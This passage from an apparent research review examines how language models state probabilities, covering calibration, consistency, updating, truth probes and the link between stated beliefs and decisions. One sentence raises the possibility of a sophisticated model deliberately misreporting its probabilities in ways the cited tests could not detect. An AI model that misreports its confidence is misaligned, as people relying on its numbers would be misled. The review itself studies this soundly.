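The last row follows from 83% of the test questions having ended in "No". A forecaster who wrote 17% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.141. The stated probabilities of the seven models scored between 0.146 and 0.185, so this constant forecast would have beaten them all. The models' AUROC was above 0.5, so their forecasts contained some information, but they were too high or too extreme for these questions. Much of the gain from both corrections probably comes from learning that "No" is the usual outcome.

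Results from Kalshi, another betting market, support this explanation. On 3,208 Kalshi questions, Platt scaling worsened Qwen3 32B's Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251, whereas the calibrator improved it to 0.228. Some of what the calibrator learned therefore carried over to a new set of questions, but its score was only modestly better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%.

The human crowd did far better than any model, but people could follow the news while a question was open, whereas the models relied on what they had learned in training.

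Dai and colleagues also found that the width of the distribution predicted the size of the error, and did so more reliably than the models' stated confidence in their own probabilities. However, part of this result is arithmetic. If a forecast of m is calibrated, its expected Brier penalty is m(1 − m), and the variance of a Beta distribution contains the same term. With α + β fixed at 10, both the variance and the expected penalty are 2.8 times as large at a mean of 0.5 as at a mean of 0.9. The width would then predict errors even if it contained no information about the strength of the evidence.

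A 50% forecast has an expected penalty of 0.25 whether it reflects good evidence or ignorance. Outcomes can therefore show whether events given 50% happen half the time, but not which of those forecasts had evidence behind them. Measuring how far each forecast moves after new information would show the difference, but Dai and colleagues leave that measurement to later work.

### Do the answers fit together?

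Consistency tests can be run before the answer is known. If a model's separate probabilities for a claim and its negation don't add up to 1, at least one of them is wrong.

*Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on 517 claims without settled answers, such as whether left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. GPT-4o generated the claims and their negations, and the researchers checked them by hand. They averaged five replies to each prompt to reduce random variation.

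On average, the probabilities in 72% of the pairs added up to a total more than 10 percentage points away from 100%, and in 64% the total was off by more than 15 points. For GPT-4o mini, the total was off by more than 10 points in 53% of pairs, and for Llama 3 8B in 94%. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt made almost no difference. A more specific version of a claim should be less likely than the original, but the models gave it a lower probability in only 58% of cases, counting ties as failures.

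Newer models may do much better. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 1. However, this test is easy to pass, because a model that answered 50% to everything would always get a total of 1.

Li and colleagues ran a test closer to a choice between true, uncertain and false. They used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels. For 60 biomedical questions, the labels were affirmative, inconclusive and negative. For 100 sentence pairs, they were entailment, neutral and contradiction, meaning that the first sentence supports the second, leaves it open or rules it out. Each label is a verdict on the text, so exactly one applies. The researchers asked about each label and its negation separately. They compared Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead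 of text.

| Probabilities | Average distance of the total from 1 | Pairs off by more than 0.1 | Both answers on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen, stated | 0.122 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Qwen, token | 0.293 | 66.5% | 41.7% |

Qwen's stated probabilities were usually consistent, and more often than Jev's, but the inconsistencies were large. In 57 of the 480 pairs, Qwen gave both the statement and its negation probabilities above 50%, or both below 50%. The token probabilities were much less consistent and tended towards "no". In 196 pairs, "no" was the more likely answer for both the statement and its negation.

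Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average when each label had its own question. The labels can't overlap, so a sum above 1 is an error. These probabilities also differed by an average of 0.09 from those Jev gave when it had to divide a total of 1 among the three labels.

A model's replies can contradict one another even when the probabilities in each reply total exactly 1. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the probabilities of true, uncertain and false for one statement, for a second statement, and for the first assuming the second is true. These nine probabilities are consistent if a single three-by-three table, with a probability for every combination of the two statements' states, could produce them all. The models' probabilities were almost never exactly consistent, but most sets of nine needed only modest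 adjustments to become so.

### How wording changes an update

Even without knowing the correct probability, researchers can check whether new information moves a model's probability in the right direction. For example, if wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, news of a water festival nearby should make rain less likely. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested 15 model set-ups on up to 240 everyday scenes. Each scene came with one sentence that made a conclusion more likely and one that made it less likely. The prompt introduced the sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

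Jhang also compared asking the model for one probability with asking it for five, each with a weight for how likely that estimate was, and taking the weighted average. The table shows five of the set-ups. Movement is the average change in the expected direction, in percentage points, and extreme replies are those of at most 5% or at least 95%.

| Model | Movement, "you learned" | Movement, "someone said" | Movement, "you learned", five estimates | Extreme replies, one estimate | Extreme replies, five estimates |
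|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 6.3 | 42.0% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.6 | 16.6 | 10.7 | 29.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 19.9 | 22.8 | 25.2% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 22.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 24.2 | 24.6 | 32.3% | 23.3% |

In all 15 set-ups, the probabilities moved in the expected direction on average, and in 13 they moved reliably less when the information was hearsay. The smaller shift could be sensible, because someone who reports a fact may be mistaken. The scenes have no agreed correct probabilities, so Jhang doesn't claim that any model's answers moved too much or too little.

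Hearsay also made more probabilities move the wrong way, with the share rising from 9.2% to 11.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Jhang concludes that reported wording changes the direction of updates as well as their size, but random variation could produce the same pattern. Asking the same question twice changed GPT-6.1 Sol's answer by 2.3 points on average and Qwen3 8B's by 9.6. If the real movement shrinks while this variation stays the same, more answers will move the wrong way by chance.

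Asking for five estimates reduced extreme replies in every set-up. It also made the two small models in the table much less responsive to evidence, so their less extreme estimates weren't better. The larger models lost little or no responsiveness.

When a model writes five estimates, their spread is a rough version of the calibrator's distribution. GPT-6.1 Sol's spread narrowed by 18% after a stated fact, and it was 9% wider after hearsay than after the same fact stated directly. A useful measure of uncertainty should behave this way, but the two small models didn't show the pattern, and Jhang looked for it only after seeing the main results.

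*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) followed this up with problems whose correct probability can be calculated. For example, if 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also flags 10% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has an 8.3% chance of having the disease. Asking for weights as well as estimates raised the average error on such problems by 2.75 percentage points. Using those weights in the average, instead of ignoring them, changed the error by only 0.05 points. The increase therefore came from the longer request, not from how the researcher combined the numbers.

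One of these later tests used three options that covered every possibility. When the model rated them together, without having to make the ratings add up to a set total, and Jhang divided each rating by their sum, the resulting probabilities had lower error in some cases. However, the tests did not confirm any gain in accuracy.

### The pull towards equal shares

Listing a state in a prompt can itself affect how much probability it gets. Psychologists have found this effect in people and call it partition dependence. Someone who knows nothing about K exclusive possibilities has reason to give each a probability of 1/K, which is 1/2 each for "true" and "false" but 1/3 each once "uncertain" is added. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* shows that people's probabilities lean towards these equal shares, and suggests that people start from equal shares and then adjust too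 little for what they know.

A question's wording alone can suggest a list of possible answers. "Will Sunday be the hottest day next week?" suggests two possibilities and a starting probability of 1/2 for Sunday, while "Which day will be the hottest next week?" suggests seven and a starting probability of 1/7. The actual chance that Sunday will be the hottest day is the same in both cases.

Fox and Rottenstreich published the early experiments on this effect in 2003. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) reports that Ding and Feldman repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 Americans. Most scenarios showed the effect again, but it was usually weaker than in the original, and two estimates were indistinguishable from zero. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that the effect remains when people can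 give a lower and an upper probability, even though a person who knows nothing could give the widest possible range.

Suppose a person or a model really estimates 10% for "true" and 90% for "false", but reports probabilities moved 30% of the way towards equal shares. With two options, it reports 0.22 for "true" and 0.78 for "false". With "uncertain" as a third option, it reports 0.17 for "true", 0.10 for "uncertain" and 0.73 for "false". "Uncertain" receives 0.10 only because the prompt mentions it. Splitting that 0.10 equally between the other two options brings "true" back to 0.22, which removes the effect of the extra option but not the original shift from 0.10 to 0.22.

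The number most at risk is therefore I. If the prompt listed "unknown" and "undetermined" as separate options, their combined share in this example would rise from 0.10 to 0.15, even though the statement was the same. A researcher could test a language model by splitting the option like this, or by comparing its answers to the same statements with and without an "uncertain" option. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache's unreported true/false replies would allow the second comparison. Their forced-allocation average for I, 0.53, is well above a third, so a pull towards equal shares can't explain all of it.

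Li and colleagues appear to have published the closest test on language models. A yes/no question about one of three labels has two possible answers, which could pull estimates towards 1/2. This would raise the average for single labels above the correct 1/3 and lower the average for their negations below the correct 2/3. Jev's average of 0.38 for single labels fits this pattern, but its average of about 0.67 for the negations doesn't. A general tendency to answer "yes" could have hidden a small pull. Li and colleagues also described the same event in two ways, as "not" one label and as "either" of the other two. People often give an event a higher probability when its parts are spelled out, but neither Jev nor Qwen did.

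### When 50% means "don't know"

People sometimes write 50% when they have no probability in mind. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, examined surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, and found suspiciously many answers of exactly 50. de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, explain that people may write "50" to express "a fifty-fifty chance" without intending a numerical probability.

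Such answers distort averages. If 80 people estimate a risk at 10% and 20 others write 50% because they don't know, the average is 18%. Deleting every 50% answer would also be a mistake, since some people mean it. In *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) treat only the excess 50% answers as expressions of ignorance and study how to redistribute them over the rest of the scale.

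An "uncertain" option provides a separate place for these answers if the prompt defines it as "don't know". Another remedy is an explicit scale. Fischhoff and De Bruin found that the excess disappeared when people chose from one instead of filling in a blank. The design of the scale was still a research question nearly twenty years later, when Bruine de Bruin and Carman tested several response formats on a national sample in the Netherlands (*Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, 2018).

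These findings are about people, and a language model may answer 50% for other reasons, such as a tendency to give round numbers. Still, the forecasting prompt has a similar problem. Under its fallback instruction, "don't know" is expressed as the base rate instead of 50%, which makes it harder to spot because base rates differ between questions.

### Does the number predict what the model does?

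A probability helps explain a decision only if it is related to that decision. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the model the same medical details and let it diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They used 200 cases for each of four problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. They ran each case five times with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning.

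Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% probability of having a condition, but diagnoses it in only one group. If the diagnosed patients turn out to be ill more often, the model's decisions contain information that is not in its stated probability. Yamin and colleagues tested for this by predicting the true condition from the stated probability alone and from the probability and the decision together.

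The actions contained information beyond the stated probabilities in all 16 combinations of model and problem, though often only a little. Knowing the action reduced the prediction error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek R1, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't remove the extra information.

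This could happen even if the models held nothing back, because their answers vary from one conversation to the next and a second response of any kind can add information. Two stated probabilities for the same patient might also predict the illness better than one. To distinguish this variation from withheld information, researchers could compare the gain from knowing the action with the gain from a second stated probability.

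Yamin and colleagues also checked whether actions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The actions clearly did so in nine combinations, and only Llama on the fever cases clearly failed. A separate test checked whether a model's probabilities were consistent with each other. If 40% of patients have a certain symptom, and a model gives a 50% chance of disease with it and 10% without it, its overall probability of disease should be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26%. The models often gave a different figure, so a model's probabilities can guide its choices even when they break the rules of probability. The models whose actions best matched their probabilities were not always the most consistent on this test.

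Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the link more broadly. They used 500 cases for each of three tasks: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting which way a social science experiment will turn out. For each case, they sent the model 16 separate requests: one for a numerical probability, two for a rating in categories and 13 for a decision.

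Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. A bet that wins four points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when the probability is above 20%. The researchers could instead tell the model to act when the probability is above 20%, or say that missing a real case is four times as bad as a false alarm. A model with a single, stable estimate should make the same choice each time.

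Smolin and Wilder then tried to summarize all of a model's answers about a case with one number, which they interpret as its degree of belief. They inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. Their main measure, concordance, works like AUROC, so random guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. Using two numbers per case instead of one didn't detectably improve the predictions.

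For the best models, the stated probability alone recovered over 90% of this predictive power. This percentage measures improvement over chance, not the proportion of choices predicted correctly. For example, if all the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability gave 0.86, the share would be 0.36 / 0.40, or 90%, because chance is 0.50. Stated probabilities recovered a much smaller share for weak models, whose decisions also depended more on wording. Some of these models needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

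Even a good summary applies to one conversation more than to the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Differences in the reasoning accounted for about half of the variation between answers to the same case. Probabilities and decisions also matched better when they followed the same reasoning. Someone who wants to use a probability to explain a decision should therefore ask for the probability after the reasoning that led to the decision, not in a new conversation.

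### Is it only generated text?

In capable models, a probability stated in one conversation predicts the model's choices in another, across 13 kinds of choice. This is strong evidence against the possibility, raised by Yamin and colleagues, that a stated probability is "simply an individual text output" with no connection to anything else the model produces.

A weaker version of the objection remains, because the decisions are also generated text, and the same learned patterns could produce both the decisions and the stated probabilities. A medical formula that used a patient's age and test results to calculate a risk score, and then a recommendation, would also behave consistently, but few people would say that it believed anything. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs. Yamin and colleagues add that their tests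 could not detect a sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its probabilities.

A number that reliably predicts what a model will do is useful to somebody using the model, whether or not it expresses a belief. The number might still be inaccurate. A model that overestimated every patient's risk and ordered tests accordingly would do well on these measures, and only the patients' results would reveal the error.

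These experiments asked for the probability of a yes/no state and had no separate share for "uncertain". The option to defer a diagnosis comes closest, and it suggests a way to test whether that share is informative. Replies such as (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), for true, uncertain and false, both convert to a probability of 0.5. Researchers could check whether the model defers or asks for more evidence more often after the second reply. If it doesn't, the "uncertain" score doesn't help predict the model's choices any better than a single probability would.

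## Evidence from token probabilities and internal states

When a model gives two statements the same written scores, it may be unable to distinguish them, or the reply format may hide a difference. Researchers can investigate this by examining the internal states of models whose weights are public. As such a model processes a text, each layer produces a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for every token. The last layer's vectors determine the token probabilities. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses vectors from any layer to predict something about the text, such as whether a statement is true.

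### A probe with three classes

Most probes for truth have only two classes, true and false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) added a third class, "neither", and tested 16 open models from 2024 with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote roughly 22,700 statements in three sets, on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Each set included both affirmative and negated statements.

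The "neither" statements use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A program generated the names based on how often one short group of letters follows another in real names. The researchers removed any that matched a database entry or closely resembled a web search result, which left 219 of 500 invented city names.

Earlier probes usually read only the last token of a statement. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing before "Latvia" settles whether the claim is true, and the signal may be strongest there rather than at the full stop. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad first train a classifier on whole statements, then use it to select the highest-scoring tokens in the part that settles the claim. They train a second classifier on those tokens. They trained three such probes, one each to separate true, false and "neither" statements from all others. A softmax function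 converts the three scores into probabilities that total 1.

Conformal prediction is a further step that decides whether the probe should give a verdict. For example, if the probabilities of true, neither and false are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, each label gets a misfit score of (1 − its probability + the highest probability among the other labels) / 2. This is 0.25 for "true", 0.75 for "neither" and 0.80 for "false". The method compares these with the misfit scores of the correct labels on a separate set of statements, and keeps a label if more than 10% of those scores are at least as high as its own. If 30% of them are at least 0.25 but only 4% are at least 0.75, the method keeps only "true", which becomes the verdict. If it keeps several labels or none, the probe gives no verdict. The labels it keeps include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average, provided that new statements resemble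 the earlier ones.

"No verdict" therefore means that it is uncertain which label fits, whereas "neither" is itself a label that the probe can assign with high confidence.

### Asking the same models directly

The researchers also gave each model the statements as multiple-choice questions and read the token probabilities of the numbered options. This resembles forced allocation, because the options share the probability distribution for a single token. The table compares the two methods by Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random guessing. The probe's results in the table cover every statement, including those that the conformal step would leave unclassified.

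| Statements | Prompt, average of 16 models | Prompt, best model | Probe trained on the same set | Probe trained on another set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 to 0.90 |
| Medicines | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| Words | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.63 to 0.70 |

Many models rarely chose "neither". The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B labeled 65% of the statements about invented cities false and only 27% "neither". The chat version of Mistral 7B overused "neither" for statements about medicines, giving that label to 97% of the statements where it was correct but also to 85% of the false ones. Small changes to the instructions, such as replacing "correct" with "true" or reordering the options, sometimes changed the results considerably.

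The Staakess statement could reasonably be called false, since no such city exists. But then its negation, "The city of Staakess is not located in Marbate", should be true. Half of the invented-city statements were negations of the other half, and the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B called 84% of the full set false. It therefore called both the statement and its negation false in at least 68% of the pairs.

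The gap between prompt and probe reflects both what the models failed to report and the probes' access to labelled data. Each probe was trained on at least about 4,000 labelled statements, while the prompt contained none. Adding a few examples of each class to the prompt would make the comparison fairer.

### What "neither" measures

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call a statement "neither" when the model's knowledge gives too little support to both the statement and its negation. "Neither" therefore means that the model is uncommitted, not that the statement has no truth value. The datasets contain no paradoxes, vague claims, moral conflicts or predictions, so the results can't show whether a model distinguishes the liar sentence from the statement about the stars.

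The "neither" class may be narrower still, because every statement in it contains invented names and no true or false statement does. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting unfamiliar strings of letters. Its success across the three sets doesn't rule this out, because all three use invented names for this class. A better test would use statements such as "The mayor of Mâcon owns a blue bicycle", in which every word is familiar but the model probably has no evidence either way. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for unknown or ambiguous facts.

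The true and false labels have a related problem, because they record what is true, not what each model has learned. If a small model has never learned that PR-104 is a treatment for tumours, that statement is "neither" for the model under the definition, but its training label is still "true".

### Are true and false opposites?

A probe's weights form a direction in the space of vectors, and a statement scores higher the further its vector lies in that direction. If truth and falsity were opposite ends of one axis, the "true" and "false" probes would point in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −1. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found similarities well above −1. They also found an average effective rank of 1.93, where 1 means the two directions lie on one line and 2 means they are fully separate.

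However, these results don't rule out a single axis for truth, because the "neither" statements also affect both probes. Suppose a model records truth on one axis and the unfamiliarity of names on another. True and false statements would lie at opposite ends of the truth axis, and statements with invented names would lie off to one side. The "true" probe has to separate true statements from both false ones and those with invented names, so its direction tilts away from the invented names. The "false" probe tilts away from them for the same reason. If the three groups formed an equilateral triangle, the direction from the other statements to the true ones and the direction from the other statements to the false ones would have a similarity of −0.5, even though true and false were exact opposites on the truth axis. To test this explanation, one could remove whatever separates invented names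 from real ones and compare the two probes' directions again.

The researchers also tested whether the "true" direction affects what a model writes. They shifted a model's vector along that direction just before the word that determines whether a claim is true, and compared the effect on the correct ending with the effect on a random one. At the stronger of two settings, the effects differed significantly in 41 of 48 combinations of model and statement set. This shows that the models use either the direction itself or something correlated with it. The researchers didn't test the "neither" direction this way, so it's possible that a probe can read that signal but the model doesn't use it.

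### Support and refutation in matched sentences

Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues looked for separate degrees of truth, indeterminacy and falsity in the language model Qwen3.5-4B. They used the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a vector in a middle layer makes the model more likely to write. The tool multiplies the vector by the average effect that changes at that layer have on the final layer, then applies the model's output step. The researchers added up the probabilities of supporting words such as "correct", refuting words such as "myth", and hedges such as "maybe".

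Their first experiment had 20 prompts of each of three kinds. In the conflict prompts, an authoritative source asserted a true fact, a weaker source denied it, and the text broke off after "Therefore, the claim that … is". Other prompts stated a false belief in the first person or began a plain fact. The results seemed to show three internal states:

- **Conflict:** refutation words were thousands of times more probable than in the plain facts.
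- **Indecision:** hedges were more probable than refutation words for all 20 false beliefs.
- **A suppressed verdict:** after the conflict prompts, refutation words became about 250 times less probable towards the output layer.

The researchers repeated the experiment with matched sentences. When the weaker source *confirmed* the fact, refutation words were still hundreds to thousands of times more probable than in the plain facts, because a sentence that ends "the claim that … is" is likely to continue with a word such as "true" or "false", whatever the evidence. Conflict itself raised their probability only about tenfold. The hedges were equally common for true beliefs. When the researchers let the model continue the conflict prompts, the continuation included an explicit verdict in 17 of 20 cases, so the model had not suppressed one.

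One measure survived, the balance of refutation over support:

B = log₁₀ F − log₁₀ T.

A sentence template that makes both kinds of word 1,000 times more probable raises both logarithms by 3, so their difference, B, doesn't change. In most layers, B was about +1.5 when the second source denied the claim, which means refutation words were about 30 times as probable as support words. When the second source confirmed the claim, B was about −1.6, which means support words were about 40 times as probable as refutation words. B had the expected sign in 18 of 20 conflict prompts and 17 of 20 agreement prompts. It was also 0.6 to 1.0 higher for false beliefs than for true ones.

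This is good evidence that the model forms an internal verdict that follows the evidence in the prompt. But it doesn't show that the model represents conflict, because B is a single number that runs from support to refutation. Two sources that both denied a claim would probably also make B positive. The model also gave too much weight to whichever source came last, and often called a true claim false after the weaker source denied it. Reversing the order of the sources would show how much of B comes from the last verb and how much from weighing the two sources.

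The same kind of control would help with written scores. A matched version of the statement about lying would be "Returning a lost wallet to its owner is morally right and wrong at the same time". If this version also got high scores for both truth and falsity, moral conflict would not explain those scores. The 110-statement study changed the prompt's framing, which tests a different explanation, so a study of conflict needs both controls.

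### What a normalized output layer allows

In the lens experiment, words of support and refutation both became more probable. The probabilities of all words still totalled 1 because the rest of the vocabulary became less probable. Most of the rise came from the template, but the result still shows that normalization doesn't force truth and falsity to trade off against each other.

An invented example shows how the output layer could distinguish conflict from ignorance. Suppose the only possible words are "true", "false" and "unclear". Raw scores of 5, 5 and 3 give softmax probabilities of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, while raw scores of 1, 1 and 3 give 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. Both sets sum to 1 before rounding, but they become identical only if a researcher discards "unclear" and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.5 each.

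Softmax also normalizes only the model's final output. The vectors inside Qwen3.5-4B have 2,560 numbers, which don't have to add up to a fixed total. One direction in these vectors could represent evidence for a claim while another represented evidence against it. The model could report this state by giving most of the next-token probability to a word such as "both", or by writing a sentence saying that the evidence conflicts.

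Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues make a narrower case for leaving the three totals unnormalized. They argue that dividing the totals by their sum would have hidden the joint rise in support and refutation, which was the sign that the template was responsible. This is a sound reason to keep the raw totals during an experiment. But B is the same with or without the division, so the finding that survived the controls doesn't depend on letting the totals exceed 1.

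Whether models represent conflict is an open question. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave every training statement exactly one label, and their final softmax step makes the probabilities of the three classes sum to one, so "true" and "false" cannot both be highly probable. Before that step, however, their separate "true" and "false" probes can both give high scores. Researchers could apply these probes to contested claims and to uncontested claims with the same wording, and check whether only the contested ones score highly on both.

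### Stated confidence and accuracy

An internal signal helps a reader only if the model uses it when stating probabilities. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied this in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families, using questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common misconceptions. They asked each question many times, counted how often the model was right, and trained a probe to predict that rate from the model's internal vectors. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80, although the prompt never mentioned confidence.

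A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances of being correct without answering. Both probes worked, but their directions were almost at right angles (cosine similarity below 0.04). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has usable information about its accuracy but fails to express it.

The similarity figure alone is weaker evidence than it seems. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle, and the two probes learned from different prompts. Two probes with perpendicular weights can also give correlated scores, because the numbers in a model's vectors are correlated. Another comparison took the average difference between vectors for high and low confidence and compared it with the average difference between vectors for high and low accuracy. The similarity reached +0.26 with the confidence-only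 prompt, so the two signals were weakly related.

When the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning that the direction for higher stated confidence pointed partly towards lower accuracy. Forced allocation also asks for a judgement and numbers together, so it could show the same effect. But the effect was observed in small models, and Michael and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length stated much better calibrated probabilities than ordinary chat models.

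Miao and Ungar could also change stated confidence by adding the confidence direction to the model's vectors. On general-knowledge questions, the average confidence of Llama 3.1 8B then ranged from 19% to 88%, compared with 49% without the change. They also used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of being right and, in a separate run, pushed its stated confidence towards that estimate. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Training the accuracy probe requires questions with known answers, so it can't be trained in this way on claims whose answers are unknown, like the one about the number of stars.

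### Coins, dice and marbles

Token probabilities are easier to check when the correct distribution is known. *Certain but not Probable* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek on ten requests such as "Flip a coin". Both models answered "heads" every time, with a token probability of almost exactly 1. When asked to roll a six-sided die, both always answered 4, which should have a probability of 1/6. GPT-4.1 gave that token a probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the prompt called the die fair.

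The 96% is the probability that GPT-4.1 will write "4" when told to roll a die, not its estimate of the chance that a real die will land on 4. If asked for that chance, the same model could write "one in six". Similarly, a high token probability for "True" may partly reflect a tendency to give that answer, so researchers need to test the probability against outcomes before treating it as the model's estimate.

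In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave language models prompts that stated the odds. One text described a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles and stopped just before the colour of the drawn marble. The right probability of "red" is 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. Although the researchers told the chat models to match their probabilities to the numbers, a rule that always gave 70% to the more numerous colour came closer to the right distributions than any of the 12 models.

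The order and names of the colours mattered too. When purple came first and white second, GPT-4o-mini put most of the probability on purple in all 100 examples, whatever the numbers of marbles. Chat training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, made the models more likely to answer with one of the two colours. It also concentrated too much probability on one of them, leaving the entropy at about half its correct value. All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the errors of current models may differ in size.

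### The evidence behind a probability

New coin tosses should change a probability of 0.5 much more when it is based on little evidence than when it is based on a lot. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this difference to measure how much evidence a model's probability is based on, testing nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters.

The models saw either a full record of 64 tosses or a summary of the counts, followed by new tosses. The researchers used the size of the resulting change to calculate how many new observations the old evidence was worth. The answer should have been 64 in both formats. It was 20 to 53 for the full record, depending on the model, and 9 to 151 for the summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

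A model's next-token probabilities could also differ from its estimates for the same coin. In Llama 3.1 8B, the token probability of heads followed the record of 64 tosses fairly closely, with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would mean following it fully. When the prompt stated the coin's rate instead, the slope was 0.01. Estimates from the three smallest models showed the reverse pattern, with slopes of 0.02 to 0.32 for the record and at least 0.5 for a stated rate.

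Li and colleagues conclude that the models store an answer but not the evidence behind it, and reread the text to work out the weight of that evidence. In one test, they changed a model's internal vectors so that it gave the answer it would have given after reading a record of tosses. Sixteen new tosses undid the change in the two models with 8 billion parameters, while a neutral passage of the same length did not.

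If "uncertain" means uncommitted belief, its score should be high after 8 tosses and lower after 64, even when the probability of heads is the same. A model that doesn't represent the amount of evidence along with its answer has no reliable basis for that score, but writing out the evidence first can provide one. When a reasoning step put the counts into the text, the model's answers gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 observations in either format. The answers followed the written count even when the model had miscounted, so the count is worth checking as well as the final numbers.
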